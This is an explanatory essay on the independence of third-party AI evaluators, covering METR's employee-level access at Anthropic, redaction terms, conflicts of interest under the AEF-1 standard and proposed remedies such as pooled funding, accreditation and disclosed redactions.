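Anthropic offered METR more access. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, broadly comparable to the access of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. This differs from Apollo's list of approved employees.

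METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, and METR can tell readers what kind of information is missing and whether it thinks the redaction was justified. METR is the only evaluator with these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the lowest and can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A reader who sees "independently evaluated by" on an Anthropic product should therefore check which tier the evaluator is in.

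METR published its first major findings from inside Anthropic on 5 November, but under different terms. They came from a separate project, begun before the embedded programme, in which METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and said this number was also very uncertain.

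Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

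Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. The redactions therefore matter more than they would for a simple count, which readers could reasonably trust. Other scientists might interpret the same evidence differently, but they can't examine it. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

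Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her personal views, had argued for a higher standard six weeks earlier. She wrote that readers generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust evaluators' decisions on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators show their evidence, outsiders can tell which ones are competent, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Published evidence also lets rival developers copy each other's safety methods, which they struggle to discuss privately for social and legal reasons. By her standard, METR's report on Anthropic was transparent about its limits but not about its evidence.

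Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That would worsen the risk METR was studying. The argument is serious, and similar to the case for withholding the method for exploiting a flaw that nobody can fix. It also suits a company that wants to keep its advantage over rivals. Anthropic could have addressed doubts about its motives at little commercial cost by letting a second evaluator see the redacted evidence and say publicly whether it supported METR's conclusions.

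METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research in one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic gave METR deeper access a few months later. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and other internal data, so this disagreement is better informed than most outside criticism.

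### Dependence on the next invitation

These examples count against the idea that evaluators simply say what companies want to hear. They are less useful for judging how often evaluators hold back, because an evaluator who drops a criticism leaves no record of it. METR was unusually frank about this in its study of four companies, saying that it relied on strong working relationships with them and that this had affected the study's design and smaller decisions along the way. It objected only to redactions it considered important enough, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

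METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. Dropping weak and irrelevant claims is good editing, but METR might have applied the same test less strictly to flattering claims, and readers can't compare how it treated the two kinds. METR says it stands by its conclusions despite these pressures.

Losing a client hurts an evaluator less if it has others. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and each controls access to its own. If one stops inviting METR, no other company can give METR the same information. Everyone involved already understands this, so it matters even if the developer never makes a threat.

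OpenAI's recent dismissals may add to the pressure by making employees more careful about what they tell evaluators. According to thezvi, the company fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. OpenAI may have had good grounds, but the dismissals could still have this effect. People who have lost their jobs are not neutral witnesses, but one of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

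### Conflicts of interest

Other critics are more worried about money and jobs. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has loopholes that are uncommon in ordinary research. AEF-1's employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone could leave the developer on Friday, start evaluating it on Monday and truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

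He gives several examples:

- One evaluator on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR could still answer no to the question about simultaneous employment.
- A researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's study of four companies, one of which was OpenAI, and the AEF-1 checklist for that study did not mention it.
- A co-author of Transluce's mental-health evaluation, which covered GPT-4o, had earlier consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to its published assessment of that model.

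None of this shows that the results were biased. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the first example is METR's own transparency section, which disclosed the job talks even though the checklist did not require it. This supports his criticism of the standard more than criticism of METR, since a less scrupulous evaluator could complete the same checklist without disclosing such talks.

Goodfire has ties to two developers. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, so Goodfire may now be assessing a competitor of one of its shareholders. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI looked much like contract work, since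 the results go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Even if this work makes OpenAI's models safer, it could be a weak basis for telling the public that they are safe.

A strict rule against past ties would also have drawbacks, because few people know how to examine the training of an advanced model, and many of them learned by working for a developer. If evaluators had to exclude everyone who had done so in the past four years, some teams would be more independent but less able to notice when a company was misleading them. A more practical rule would require evaluators to disclose all recent ties and would exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer or is discussing a job there.

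### Comparing the remedies

Pooled funding separates an evaluator's income from any particular developer. Suppose five developers each pay $10 million a year into a fund, and an independent board chooses the evaluators. A developer that withdrew in retaliation would cut the fund by a fifth, while an evaluator it had paid directly might lose all its income. METR relies on donations, some of them from pooled philanthropic funds. According to its account of its finances, METR has never accepted money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It uses large amounts of free model access from the companies, which it would otherwise have to buy. Transluce accepts donations from developers' employees but discloses them.

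Funding from donors can also create conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. Developers can still refuse access to even a well-funded evaluator.

Accreditation would let an outside body decide who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator. It could check for recent employment at a developer, require secure handling of data and withdraw approval from an evaluator that hid a conflict. This would make it harder for a developer to choose an unqualified evaluator that will go easy on it. The forum's standard, AEF-1, could be a starting point, but evaluators should not be the only people who write and enforce their own rules. Transluce, for example, chairs the forum and works under the standard. Even with accreditation, a developer could pick the least demanding evaluator on the approved list unless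 someone else makes the choice.

Giving public authorities powers of access deals with the developer's control most directly. Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. However, Anthropic chose METR and invited it in voluntarily, while a bank doesn't choose its inspectors and can't send them away after a critical report. The EU's AI Office comes closer to the banking model because it can appoint independent experts itself. An evaluator backed by legal powers would have less need to protect its relationship with the company.

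Such powers take years to establish, and governments have their own reasons for secrecy. The EU and California both keep incident reports confidential, so an official evaluator might see everything and tell the public less than METR did. A government could also pressure evaluators, for instance to play down a problem at a company it considers strategically important. A law granting access would therefore need to protect the evaluator's right to publish its conclusions.

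Disclosing redactions is the easiest remedy, because it needs only a clause in the next contract. The evaluator would say what kind of evidence is missing, who asked for its removal, why, and how much the conclusions depend on it. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI and METR's with Anthropic already allow most of this. If the contract for METR and Redwood's pilot had included the same clause, readers of the summary would at least have known whether OpenAI had removed anything.

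Readers cannot check redacted evidence, even when the redaction is disclosed. When a company removes most of the evidence, as Anthropic did, readers mainly learn from the disclosure how much they are taking on trust. A second accredited evaluator, paid from a common fund and chosen by someone other than the developer, could read the full version and publish its own view. IBBIS gives qualified biologists access to hazardous DNA sequences in a similar way. A few more people would see the developer's secrets, but the public could find out whether two independent groups had interpreted the same evidence differently.
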